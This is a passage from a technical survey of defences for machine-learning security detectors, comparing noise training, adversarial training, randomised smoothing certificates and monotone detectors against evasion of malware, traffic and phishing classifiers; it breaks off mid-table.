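Training on noisy copies is therefore approximately the same as training on the originals with a penalty on the squared gradient of the output y. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which keeps a fitted function smooth by penalising its derivatives. Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, in which the squared gradient is divided by y(1 − y).

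Adversarial training brings in the gradient directly. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, expanded the worst-case loss in the same way and stopped at the first term:

largest J(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ≈ J(x) + ε‖∇J‖*

The star marks the dual norm, which measures how much a change within the budget can achieve. It is the L2 norm for an L2 budget and the sum of absolute values for an L∞ budget. If each training step uses the original and the attacked copy in equal parts, the penalty is halved. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues contrasted this with Bishop's result, noting that an attacker's changes to separate features add up, whereas random changes tend to cancel.

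The adversarial penalty is much larger than the noise penalty. Suppose the PDF detector turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The malicious file's score of 0.6 becomes a 65 per cent probability of being malicious, and its cross-entropy loss is 0.44. Noise with σ = 0.1 adds about 0.008 to the average loss. An L2 attack of the same typical length, 0.2, adds about 0.19 by the first-order formula, which is some 23 times as much even though the detector has only four features. The ratio grows as the perturbations shrink, because halving their size halves the adversarial penalty but quarters the noise penalty.

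In linear regression, where the model predicts a number as x·β, neither penalty needs an approximation. If r is the prediction error on an example, noise training minimises the average of r² + σ²‖β‖². This is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the coefficients β towards zero. Training against an L2 attack minimises the average of (|r| + ε‖β‖)², which expands to

r² + 2ε|r|‖β‖ + ε²‖β‖²

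With ε = σ√n, the last term alone is n times the ridge penalty. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares the two objectives, and *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) reports that adversarial training sometimes reaches much the same solution as methods that shrink the coefficients. The two penalties can therefore favour similar models, even when they differ greatly in strength.

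### Why the gain is real but limited

A penalty on the gradient can make evasion harder. Suppose two features always have the same value in the training data, for example because two parsers count the same embedded scripts. A detector could put a weight of 1 on one of them or ½ on each, and every training file would get the same score either way. The squared gradient is 1 with the single weight and ½ with the even split, so noise training leads to the even split. For a file with a score of 1, this raises the L2 distance to the boundary from 1 to 1.41, because the attacker now has to falsify both counts.

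The even split gives no extra protection against an L∞ attack. The absolute weights sum to 1 in both detectors, so an attacker can bring either score to zero by changing each feature by 1, but not by less. Noise training penalises the L2 length of the gradient, so any protection under another norm is a by-product.

A smaller gradient does not prove that a detector is safer. Halving a linear detector's weights and constant halves its gradient but does not move its boundary. An input's distance from the boundary depends on its score divided by the gradient, so noise training helps only if the gradient shrinks proportionally more than the score. The smaller loss gradients that Zantedeschi and colleagues measured are therefore consistent with a gain in robustness but do not prove one.

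In linear regression, the defender can make up the difference by multiplying σ by √n, which turns the ridge penalty into nσ²‖β‖², as large as the last term of the adversarial objective. For a CIFAR-10 network, though, this would raise σ from 0.1 to 5.5 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, and the noise would completely obscure the image. The expansion behind Bishop's result fails at much smaller σ, and so does the assumption that a noisy copy should keep the original label. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, pointed out that strong noise also harms performance on ordinary inputs, because the network has to give the same answer to two very different versions of one example.

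They were also concerned that in high dimensions a few noisy copies may give a poor estimate of the average loss. They replaced the copies with an approximate formula for the network's average output under noise, which gave as much robustness to noise as enlarging the data 3 to 21 times with noisy copies. The formula reduces the computation needed for noise training, but the training still targets an average, and even an exact average can hide a rare, severe error.

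Training on noise also does not eliminate errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15 and tested it on the same kind of noise. It correctly classified 99.9 per cent of the noisy training images but only 77.5 per cent of the noisy test images. With σ = 0.1 in both training and testing, about 40 per cent of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 under noise. If the decision boundary near those images is flat, each is within a distance of 0.31 of a misclassified input, while the noise the network trained on had a typical length of 5.54.

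The theory thus predicts some gain against optimised attacks, but smaller than the gain against noise or the gain from adversarial training. The worst loss within a budget is never below the average loss, so training that lowers the worst case also limits the average, but the reverse does not follow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, found this pattern across 229 image models. They report that adversarial training usually improved resistance to random perturbations as well, but "not vice versa". *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), in its related-work section, describes random perturbations as giving near-zero worst-case robustness. That claim is stronger than the geometry supports, since a flat boundary pushed away from noisy copies is further away for an attacker too.

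### Where the geometry breaks down

All of this relies on small changes to many features adding up in the score. A classifier can prevent that by ignoring small changes. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a network that first rounds each pixel to the nearer value doesn't react to changes below about 0.5. Ford and colleagues examined the adversarially trained MNIST network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which seems to have learned a threshold of this kind. It resists small L∞ attacks, but its accuracy on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2 per cent, against 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. With a decision boundary like this, the error rate under noise is a poor guide to how small a change an attacker needs, and resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to noise.

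A decision tree classifies files using only thresholds. It might test whether the page count is above 0.35, then whether the script count is above 0.6. Bishop's derivation does not apply because a tree has no gradient to penalise, but noise training can still affect where the thresholds fall. If the harmless files have page counts near 0.5 and the malicious ones near 0.2, ordinary training may place the threshold anywhere in the gap. Noisy copies spread both groups into the gap, so the split with the fewest errors is near the middle. This is also the safest place against an attacker who changes the page count.

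A single split in a decision tree acts like a weighted sum with all the weight on one feature. Franceschi and colleagues used this case to show that the gap between noise and attack can vanish. Under an L∞ budget, only the change to that feature matters, and random noise can change it nearly as much as an attacker can. Under an L2 budget, the attacker keeps the full √n advantage by putting all of its change into one feature, while noise spreads its change over all of them. Whether direction matters for a tree therefore depends partly on the norm. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees with different thresholds, lies somewhere between a tree and a weighted sum. One small change may flip only a few votes, but an attacker can combine changes that flip votes in the same direction.

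Gaussian noise also poorly represents attacks on discrete features. Many malware detectors use features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a program calls a particular system function. Noise with σ = 0.1 might turn a 1 into 0.93 or 1.08, values that no real program produces. Moving a feature past the halfway point takes noise of more than five standard deviations, which occurs about three times in ten million. The training data therefore contain almost no flipped features, even though an attacker can only change these features by flipping them.

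Random flips would be a fairer comparison with such an attack. Suppose that all weights are 1 or −1 and that a random flip is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Ten random flips then move the score by about √10, or 3.2, while ten chosen ones lower it by 10. The advantage of choosing is therefore the square root of the number of flips, whether the detector has 100 binary features or 10,000. The advantage is larger when the weights are unequal, because the attacker flips the features with the largest weights. Random flips may also lower a malicious file's score on average, if most of the features typical of malicious files are present and most of those typical of harmless files are absent. The average change is then roughly in the direction the attacker would choose.

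## The case for adding noise at prediction time as well

Training on noisy copies cannot rule out a narrow region of errors very close to an input. In randomised smoothing, the detector labels many noisy copies of each input and returns the most common label. A region too narrow for the copies to hit cannot change the result of this vote. On this view, the vote provides the security, and training with noise only prepares the detector for it.

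Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They cite Zantedeschi and colleagues among the researchers who had suggested noise training to supplement or replace adversarial training. Their own aim was to use a classifier that is accurate under noise to build a second classifier with a provable guarantee.

### From votes to a certified radius

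The base classifier f labels the noisy copies, and the smoothed classifier g returns the winner:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ξ) = c) is largest, with ξ ∼ N(0, σ²I)

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by sampling:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, run f on each, and take the most common label as the candidate class A. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies.
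2. Draw a much larger batch, 100,000 in their experiments, and count how many copies f labels A. The batch has to be fresh, because the one that picked the winner would flatter it.
3. From this count, compute p_A, a lower bound on the true probability of A. They set the bound so that it would be too high at most once in 1,000 runs.
4. If p_A is above one half, return A together with a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

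The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class. In practice the defender sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any change to the input with an L2 length below R leaves the answer of g the same, whoever computes the change and however they do it.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and f assigns label A to about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. Then p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Their Φ⁻¹ values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. For a detector with 75 features, the noise has a typical length of 2.2, nearly four times the radius.

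The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so the label can still be wrong. A detector that labels every file harmless would have a large certified radius on every malicious file. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

### Why a small change cannot swing the vote

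The proof for two classes starts with a fixed change δ to the input x. The defender knows only that the base classifier f assigns label A to at least a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of x. The proof works by finding the base classifier that meets this condition and assigns A to the smallest fraction of the noisy copies of x + δ.

That classifier should withhold label A at points that are rare among the copies of x but common among the copies of x + δ. For two normal distributions with the same σ, the ratio between the two densities grows steadily in the direction of δ and doesn't change at right angles to it. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. By the half-space formula, the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the input by δ brings it closer by ‖δ‖, so the share of votes for A becomes

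Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

After a perturbation δ, the probability of class A under noise is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more than two classes, the runner-up, B, can gain votes while A loses them. In the worst case, the two tie when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ equals Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

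Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier would produce the same vote shares around x but a different answer at x + δ. The theorem holds regardless of how f works, so it applies to a neural network, a random forest or a commercial detector that the defender can only query.

With the linear PDF detector, g gives the same labels as f. Noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so most copies fall on the same side of the boundary as the original. At σ = 0.1, about 98.8 per cent of the malicious file's copies keep their label. The radius is 0.1 × 2.27, or 0.23, which is exactly the file's distance from the boundary. The attacker's padding, which has length 0.5, still evades detection. Smoothing makes a classifier more robust only where its boundary is folded or spiky enough for averaging to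 straighten it.

### What noise training contributes

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the vote is usually poor if the classifier was trained only on clean data. At σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is typically at an ℓ2 distance of 13.9 from the original. Such copies are unlike anything in the clean training data, so the classifier's votes may be spread across many classes or fall on a single one. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier with Gaussian noise augmentation at the same σ they used for the vote.

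Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much this training matters for security data. The detectors were two eight-billion-parameter language models that received the features of each network connection as text. Li fine-tuned each model with and without noisy copies (two per example, σ = 0.25), then took 200 votes for each test connection. The table gives the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05.

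| Dataset and model | Trained on clean data | Trained on noisy copies as well |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 20.6% | 76% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 33.3% | 82% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 100% |

Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time on the first dataset and 33 per cent on the second, so three of the four clean-trained models did no better than chance. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, certified accuracy stayed at 10 per cent or below with two noisy copies per example, but rose to 76 per cent for LLaMA3 and 69 per cent for Qwen3 with four.

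Noise training therefore determines whether the vote produces a usable certificate. But a noise-trained model that makes only one prediction per query has no certificate, because the certificate is calculated from the vote counts.

### The cost of voting

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and a CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds. Predicting a label without certifying a radius needs fewer noisy copies. An ImageNet prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of pictures because the leading label was not clearly ahead. It abstained on 1 per cent with 10,000 copies.

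Security detectors can be much faster to certify because many of them are small networks. In *BARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) certified 10,000 harmless connections in about 30 seconds, with 10,000 votes each. By contrast, certifying 120 to 168 connections at three noise levels with Li's language models took one to two hours, even with only 200 votes each.

Accuracy is the other cost. More noise makes larger radii possible but also hides more of what distinguishes the classes. The 2019 results on ImageNet show both effects, with the best σ for each radius:

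| L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 can change one pixel across its whole range, or 1,000 pixels by about 3 per cent of the range each.

These figures are out of date, but the two requirements behind them remain. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, still list the many passes through the model as a limitation of smoothing. They apply it to the encoders of large image-and-text models. An encoder turns a picture into an internal list of numbers, which is the "feature space" of the title and not the vector that a security detector receives. Their guarantee is a lower bound on how similar this list stays when someone alters the picture.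 They found that encoders without noise training gave weak guarantees. Retraining such large models is expensive, so they left the encoder unchanged and trained a small noise remover to go before it and a correction module to go after it.

Abstention is a bigger problem in security than in image research. An attacker may be able to alter an input so that the votes split almost evenly, and Cohen and colleagues warn that this can make the classifier abstain at a high rate. A mail gateway must then either block the file or let it through. If it lets the file through, the attacker has evaded it without winning the vote.

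An alternative that takes less computation is to add noise to each query and answer once, without a vote or a certificate. This may spoil a perturbation that only just crosses the boundary, but an attacker can allow for the noise by choosing a change that works on average over many random draws. The attacker can also try repeatedly. At σ = 0.1, the PDF detector mislabels about 1 per cent of the noisy copies of the malicious file, so an attacker who sends the unaltered file 100 times will probably get it through at least once. Early defences that took a vote but gave no certificate were less likely to be fooled by a single lucky draw, but their users still couldn't tell how large a change the defences would withstand.

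### Noise shaped to network traffic

The standard radius is the same in every direction, which suits pixels better than traffic features. A detector may tolerate large changes in a connection's duration but react to tiny changes in its packet sizes. Isotropic noise, which has the same σ for every feature, has to be small enough for the most sensitive feature, even if the detector could tolerate more noise in the others.

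BARS, short for boundary-adaptive randomized smoothing, gives each feature i its own noise scale wᵢ. A search procedure first sets the relative scales by moving noisy copies towards the decision boundary, then adjusts the overall scale to make the average radius as large as possible. The guarantee of the basic version, BARS-L, covers every change δ for which

√(Σᵢ (δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This is the standard theorem applied after dividing each feature by its noise scale. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends further along features with more noise. If only feature i changes, the certificate covers changes up to wᵢΦ⁻¹(p_A). If several features change, a larger change in one reduces how much the others can change.

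Wang and colleagues tested three neural traffic detectors on ten classes of traffic and summarised each region by its radius averaged over the features. BARS-L gave a larger average radius than isotropic noise for all ten classes. For harmless traffic in ACID, a detector that sorts traffic into known classes, the average rose from 0.31 to 0.40. For one type of denial-of-service traffic in another detector, CADE, it nearly tripled, from 0.0035 to 0.0097, but was still tiny.

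But an average radius can be misleading, because an attacker will choose the features with the smallest radii. For another type of denial-of-service traffic in ACID, the average was 0.19, but the radius for the number of bytes in the sender's initial window was 0.05. Changing that feature alone by 6 per cent of its range takes the input outside the certified region.

The more elaborate version, BARS-G, also changes the shape of the noise distribution, and produced most of the largest averages. However, its theorem doesn't establish that the deployed detector, which uses the same noise distribution for every input, gives the altered input the same label as the original. The theorem compares the original input under one noise distribution with the altered input under another that depends on δ. The defender doesn't know δ and so cannot draw noise from the second distribution.

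Wang and colleagues also retrained ACID on noisy copies and attacked it with altered password-guessing traffic, allowing each feature to change by up to 0.2. PGD's success rate fell from 100 per cent against the original detector to 48 per cent after training on isotropic noise and 45 per cent after training on BARS-L noise. An attack that used a second neural network to generate the perturbations still succeeded every time after isotropic noise training, and 85 per cent of the time after BARS-L training. The benefit of noise training therefore depended on the attack, and a certificate is supposed to remove that uncertainty.

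Li added noise only to the features that an attacker controls directly, which were 14 of 25 in CIC-IDS-2018 and 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021. A remote attacker can set the destination port and the size of outgoing packets, for example, but not the number of bytes that the server sends back. The standard guarantee, with radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), holds for changes confined to the features that receive noise.

With the same noise-trained LLaMA3 model on CIC-IDS-2018, this restricted noise gave a certified accuracy of 76 per cent, against 4 per cent for noise on all features. Most of the difference arose because the model had trained on noise in only 14 features and abstained on 68 per cent of connections when the other 11 were noisy as well. Compared with models trained on noise in every feature, the advantage on this dataset shrank to between 4 and 19 points. Adding noise to the same number of randomly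 chosen features gave results within 2 points of the restricted noise on average. Matching the noise in training to the noise in the vote therefore mattered more than identifying what the attacker controls.

The restriction also leaves out some side effects. An attacker who sends larger packets also changes the connection's overall data rate, but Li's certificate holds only for changes that leave such indirectly controlled features alone. With 200 votes and σ = 0.25, the certificate also cannot cover a change to even one TCP flag, an on-off marker in a packet's header. Changing a flag moves that feature by a full unit, and the certified radius cannot exceed 0.46 even if every vote agrees. Li argues that the certificate is conservative for these flags because a change of 0.15 cannot turn a 0 into a 1, but that argument does not address an attacker who sets the flag.

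### A malware detector that drops groups of features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection*, from April 2026, applies smoothing to Windows programs described by 2,381 features. The researchers divided these into groups of about 50. For each vote, the detector alters the vector as in training, setting a fifth of the groups to zero and adding noise (σ = 0.3) to a tenth of the remaining features. It takes 50 votes, computes a lower bound p_A on the majority's share, and reports a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the paper's example, 90 votes out of 100 give a lower bound of 0.78 and a radius of 0.23.

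The stated guarantee is that changing the feature vector by an L2 distance less than this radius cannot alter the label. But the formula comes from Cohen and colleagues, whose proof requires noise on every feature of every copy, and a different kind of noise needs its own proof. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the general principle that a smoothing guarantee depends on how much the noise distributions around two inputs differ. In the malware detector, most features receive no noise in most copies, so even a tiny change to a feature can go unmasked in most of the votes.

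A small example shows how the formula can fail. Suppose the base classifier uses one feature and classifies a file as malicious if the value is below 1.05. A malicious file has the value 1. The value becomes 0 in 20 per cent of copies, stays at 1 in 72 per cent and receives noise in 8 per cent. About 96 per cent of the copies are classified as malicious, and with 48 votes out of 50 the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. The attacker then raises the value to 1.1, which is within that radius. About three quarters of the copies are now classified as harmless, and the label flips.

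Dropping groups could in principle support a different guarantee, because changing a group cannot affect copies that lack it. This would protect the majority only if each group were missing from more than half of the copies, and here each is missing from only a fifth.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. The researchers rewrote malware with PyMetaEngine, a program that alters code without changing what it does. The unprotected model still detected 99.80 per cent of the rewritten files, and the smoothed model detected 99.86 per cent. A clear gap appeared only after the researchers also disturbed the feature vectors at random. With a tenth of the groups affected, the unprotected model detected 94.77 per cent and the smoothed model 99.86 per cent; with 40 per cent affected, they detected 84.14 and 99.60 per cent. The smoothed model had trained on disturbances of this kind, which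 were not chosen to cause errors. The results are good evidence of resistance to random damage, but they provide little evidence about evasion because the unprotected model already detected nearly all the rewritten files.

### The radius beside a realistic change

Many traffic detectors standardise their features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose connections average 20 packets, with a standard deviation of 10, and an attacker adds 30 packets to an average connection. This moves the packet count by three standard deviations, so the change has an L2 length of at least 3. A radius of 0.58 covers five extra packets, provided no other feature changes.

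More noise would extend the radius, but even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is at most about 3.8σ. Certifying a change of length 3 therefore requires a σ of at least 0.79. Every feature would then vary by most of a standard deviation at once, which could easily hide the differences the detector relies on.

The radius is more restrictive for some features than for others. A few enormous downloads can inflate the standard deviation of a byte count so much that 0.58 standard deviations amounts to megabytes, more than many attackers need. A change outside the radius may still fail, since the theorem covers only changes within it.

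A more direct remedy is to define the certified region by the changes an attacker makes to the traffic. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish additive changes, such as padding or delaying packets, from discrete ones, such as inserting dummy packets, and argue that earlier certificates handle combinations of the two poorly. Their method accounts for both when generating the copies for the vote. In tests on six traffic-analysis models and two datasets, they report much stronger guarantees against combined attacks than earlier methods gave.

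## The case that attackers change real objects, not feature vectors

Padding a packet changes network traffic, and the feature vector changes only as a result. Critics who start from this fact object to the shape of Gaussian noise as well as its direction. The noise changes every feature slightly and independently of the others. Editing a program, a web page or a connection almost never produces such a change, so noisy copies may prepare a detector for inputs it will never receive.

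### From the object to the vector

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out this view formally. They describe feature extraction as a function φ, the feature mapping, which takes a real object z in the problem space to a vector x in the feature space:

φ(z) = x

For the PDF detector, φ is the program that counts scripts, attached files, pages and fonts.

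An attacker who has computed a harmless-looking vector still needs a file that produces it, which means inverting the feature mapping φ. For most security data, there is no general way to do this. Many files can share one vector, since even unrelated documents can have the same four counts. Other vectors match no file, such as one with 2.4 scripts.

The mapping from object to feature vector can also discard most of the object. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) studies Android detectors that record which of 10,000 chosen strings (permissions, function calls, web addresses) an app contains. In the training data, this vocabulary covered a median of 28 per cent of an app's strings. Two apps that differ only in strings outside the vocabulary have identical vectors.

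The gradient gives a direction in feature space, but this is little help in editing software. φ counts and parses, so it has no derivative that would translate the direction into an edit, and the attacker has to search by changing the object, running φ and checking the score. The problem hardly arises with images, because the features are the pixels, and an attacker can round the computed values and write them straight into the file.

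### What a real change has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues identified four constraints on such a change:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain edits, for example adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run tests on both.
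- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it, which is hard to check automatically.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any cleaning before classification. An attack that only adds unused permissions to an app, for instance, fails if the defender strips them out.

Research covers these constraints unevenly. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) reviews 53 papers on attacks against models that use tabular data, such as loan records or traffic statistics. Based on their titles and abstracts, 23 examined whether the altered records were feasible, but only one explicitly examined plausibility.

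Meeting the constraints usually changes more features than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features and write them as a vector η. If the attacker wanted the change δ, the altered object has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where T is the edit. An attacker who adds a function call to an app, for example, must also supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on. These additions can raise or lower the score, and the same edit can have different side effects in two different programs. In the PDF example, new pages of text may need a new font. That would help the attacker, because the detector treats fonts as a sign of harmlessness, but a side effect that added a script would do the opposite.

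To show that realisable attacks are practical, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, using a dataset of about 170,000 apps. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly to force an attacker to change more features. They produced an evasive version of every malicious app that either detector had caught, except for apps on which the transplantation software crashed. The code injection usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

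Sec-SVM forced attackers to change more features, but this hardly mattered because one piece of transplanted code changes many features at once. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in size and other general statistics from those that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that measuring an attacker's effort by a norm had overstated the benefit of the hardening. The hardening also reduced detection of the unaltered malware in the test set, from 90 per cent with DREBIN to 69 per cent with Sec-SVM.

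They didn't test noise training, but their result is relevant to it. A penalty on the squared gradient also favours evenly spread weights, as the example with two script counters showed. If the attacker can alter many features with one edit, spreading the weights protects the model less than the L2 distance to the boundary suggests.

### What Gaussian noise gets wrong

Ordinary Gaussian noise perturbs every feature, including those the attacker cannot set. For example, a phisher who registered a web domain yesterday cannot make it two years old. In network traffic, an attacker may directly control one feature but not a closely related one. Li counts the delays between an attacker's own packets as directly controllable, but not the average delay over both directions, which also depends on the server. Training on noise in features the attacker cannot set makes the detector less sensitive to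 them, although they may be its most trustworthy evidence.

**Integer and categorical values.** Rounding can fix a noisy count, turning 2.4 scripts into 2, but it can't fix features that stand for categories. One of Li's datasets codes the network service as one of 66 numbers, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so neighbouring codes are about 0.015 apart. Noise with σ = 0.25 shifts the code with a standard deviation of about 16 places, and the order of the codes has no meaning. A noisy copy of a web connection may therefore have the code of an unrelated service, while its other features still describe web traffic.

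Norms are also a poor measure of changes to categorical features. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Only one feature changes, so the L0 norm is 1, but the correct decision may change too.

Independent Gaussian noise ignores the dependencies between features. A connection with 20 packets and 10,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. If an attacker adds ten packets of 100 bytes, the three features become 30, 11,000 and 367, which remain consistent. Independent noise might raise the packet count, lower the byte count and leave the average unchanged, which is impossible in a real connection. A simple consistency check would reject such a record before it reached the detector. The noisy copies also seldom contain the combined shift in all three features that a real attack produces.

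Adding content to a file is usually easier than removing it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, note that existing tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically, but removing a statically imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware may not have. Additions alone can be enough to evade detection. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which inserting content into malicious PDF files cut their scores on the detector PDFrate from nearly 100 per cent to a median of about 33 per cent.

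Gaussian noise is symmetric, so half of its changes to any feature are in the wrong direction. With the four features of the PDF detector, one noisy copy in 16 raises all of them. With 30 features, about one copy in a billion would.

Gaussian noise makes many small changes, while an attacker may make a few large ones. Changes to an image need to be small because a person will look at the result. Gimenez and colleagues argue that nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so an attacker can change a great many of them as long as the program still works. On this argument, any defence that relies on perturbations being small, including the certificates from randomised smoothing, assumes a limit that the attacker does not have.

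### Thirty features of a phishing site

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, used a standard dataset of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. Each feature is −1 if it suggests phishing, 0 if neutral and 1 if it suggests a legitimate site.

Suppose a defender trains on copies of these vectors with Gaussian noise added at σ = 0.3. To move a given feature from −1 to 1, the noise must add at least 2, or 6.7 standard deviations. The probability of this is about 1 in 10¹¹. The training set contains about 3,700 phishing sites. Even with ten noisy copies of each site, and with every feature starting at −1, the chance that noise moves any feature to 1 anywhere in the training data is about 1 in 70,000.

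The problem is that the noise is spread over all 30 features, not that it is too small. About 4 per cent of the noise vectors are longer than the attacker's single edit, which has an L2 length of 2.

The calculation depends on the scale. If the defender rescales the features to run from 0 to 1, the same σ is twice as large relative to the range, and the full move takes 3.3 standard deviations, which happens about once in 2,300 draws. Noise can also affect a model without producing the full move. A decision tree that splits halfway between −1 and 1 treats 0.1 the same as 1, and on the original scale noise also crosses that threshold about once in 2,300 draws. Those few crossings would have little effect on training, because thousands of copies of legitimate sites fall on the same side of the split.

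Allagan and colleagues modelled the attacker as someone who removes suspicious signs from a site, so features could only move towards 1. They gave every edit an effort score. Moving a surface feature, such as the site's certificate, up by one step scores 1, meaning it takes no more than a day. A step scores 3 for features such as how long the domain is registered for, and 4 for the domain's age or its traffic, which take weeks or months to build up. For each phishing site that a model had caught, an exhaustive search found the set of edits with the lowest total score that made the model label the site legitimate.

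Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and three models built from many decision trees all looked excellent on unaltered sites. Their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random phishing site as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, was between 0.979 and 0.995.

The median evasion cost was 2 for all four models, from the least accurate to the most accurate. A cost of 2 corresponds to moving one surface feature from −1 to 1, or to two single steps. About 31 per cent of the sites needed only one step, and all 300 sites in the comparison could evade all four models within the maximum budget of 18. Three features accounted for 82 to 96 per cent of the edits, depending on the model, whereas Gaussian noise with equal variance in every feature would put 90 per cent of its variance into the other 27.

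Removing surface features helped only when attackers had no low-cost change left. Allagan and colleagues built a set of eight mostly slow-changing features that still included the certificate. The median cost of evasion stayed at 2, and nearly all evasions began with the certificate. When they also ruled out making features such as domain age fully legitimate, 17–19 per cent of phishing sites could no longer evade the tree-based models, but every site could still evade logistic regression. The smaller set also reduced accuracy on unaltered sites from 93–97 per cent to 87–90 per cent.

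Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features, not the choice of model, determines robustness. In support, they prove that if a given share of detected sites can evade a model with one edit of the lowest cost, the model cannot raise the cost of evasion for that share. This is true almost by definition. But the share depends on the model, and a model that gave low-cost features little weight could reduce it. None of the four models was trained to resist attack, with noise or otherwise, so their common median of 2 doesn't show what such training could achieve.

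The costs are also assumptions, and doubling the cost of surface edits doubles the median. The edits are more realistic than noise, but Allagan and colleagues made them to vectors in an old dataset, not to working web pages, so they did not check for side effects.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

If attackers mostly add content, a defender can build a detector whose score never falls when content is added. Such a detector is monotone. The PDF detector is not, because extra pages and fonts lower its score. A monotone version might use only the scripts (x₁) and attached files (x₂):

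g′(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.4

The malicious file scores 0.6 before and after the padding, so the detector catches it both times. But the new detector wrongly flags a long, harmless form with many scripts, whose vector is (0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8). The form scored −0.9 on the original detector and scores 0.5 on the new one. Its length can no longer lower its score, because an attacker could fake length.

Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if no sequence of the edits available to the attacker can turn a "malicious" verdict into "harmless". This is guaranteed, however many edits the attacker makes, if the edits can only raise the features and raising a feature never lowers the score. A count of sections in a program meets the first condition if the attacker can only add sections. A histogram of byte frequencies does not, because adding text lowers the share of every byte value that the new text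 lacks.

They also proved that, conversely, any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one by transforming its features. In the simplest case, though, the transformed feature is just the detector's verdict, so the proof doesn't show how to find a good detector.

In experiments on Windows programs, Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features they chose because attackers would find them hard to lower. They ran eight attacks that alter real programs, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 detected malware samples per model. Their own method, ERDALT, learns combinations of features that known attacks cannot lower and feeds them to a monotone network. The table's last column gives the share of samples for which every attack failed.

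| Detector | Features | AUC | Never evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
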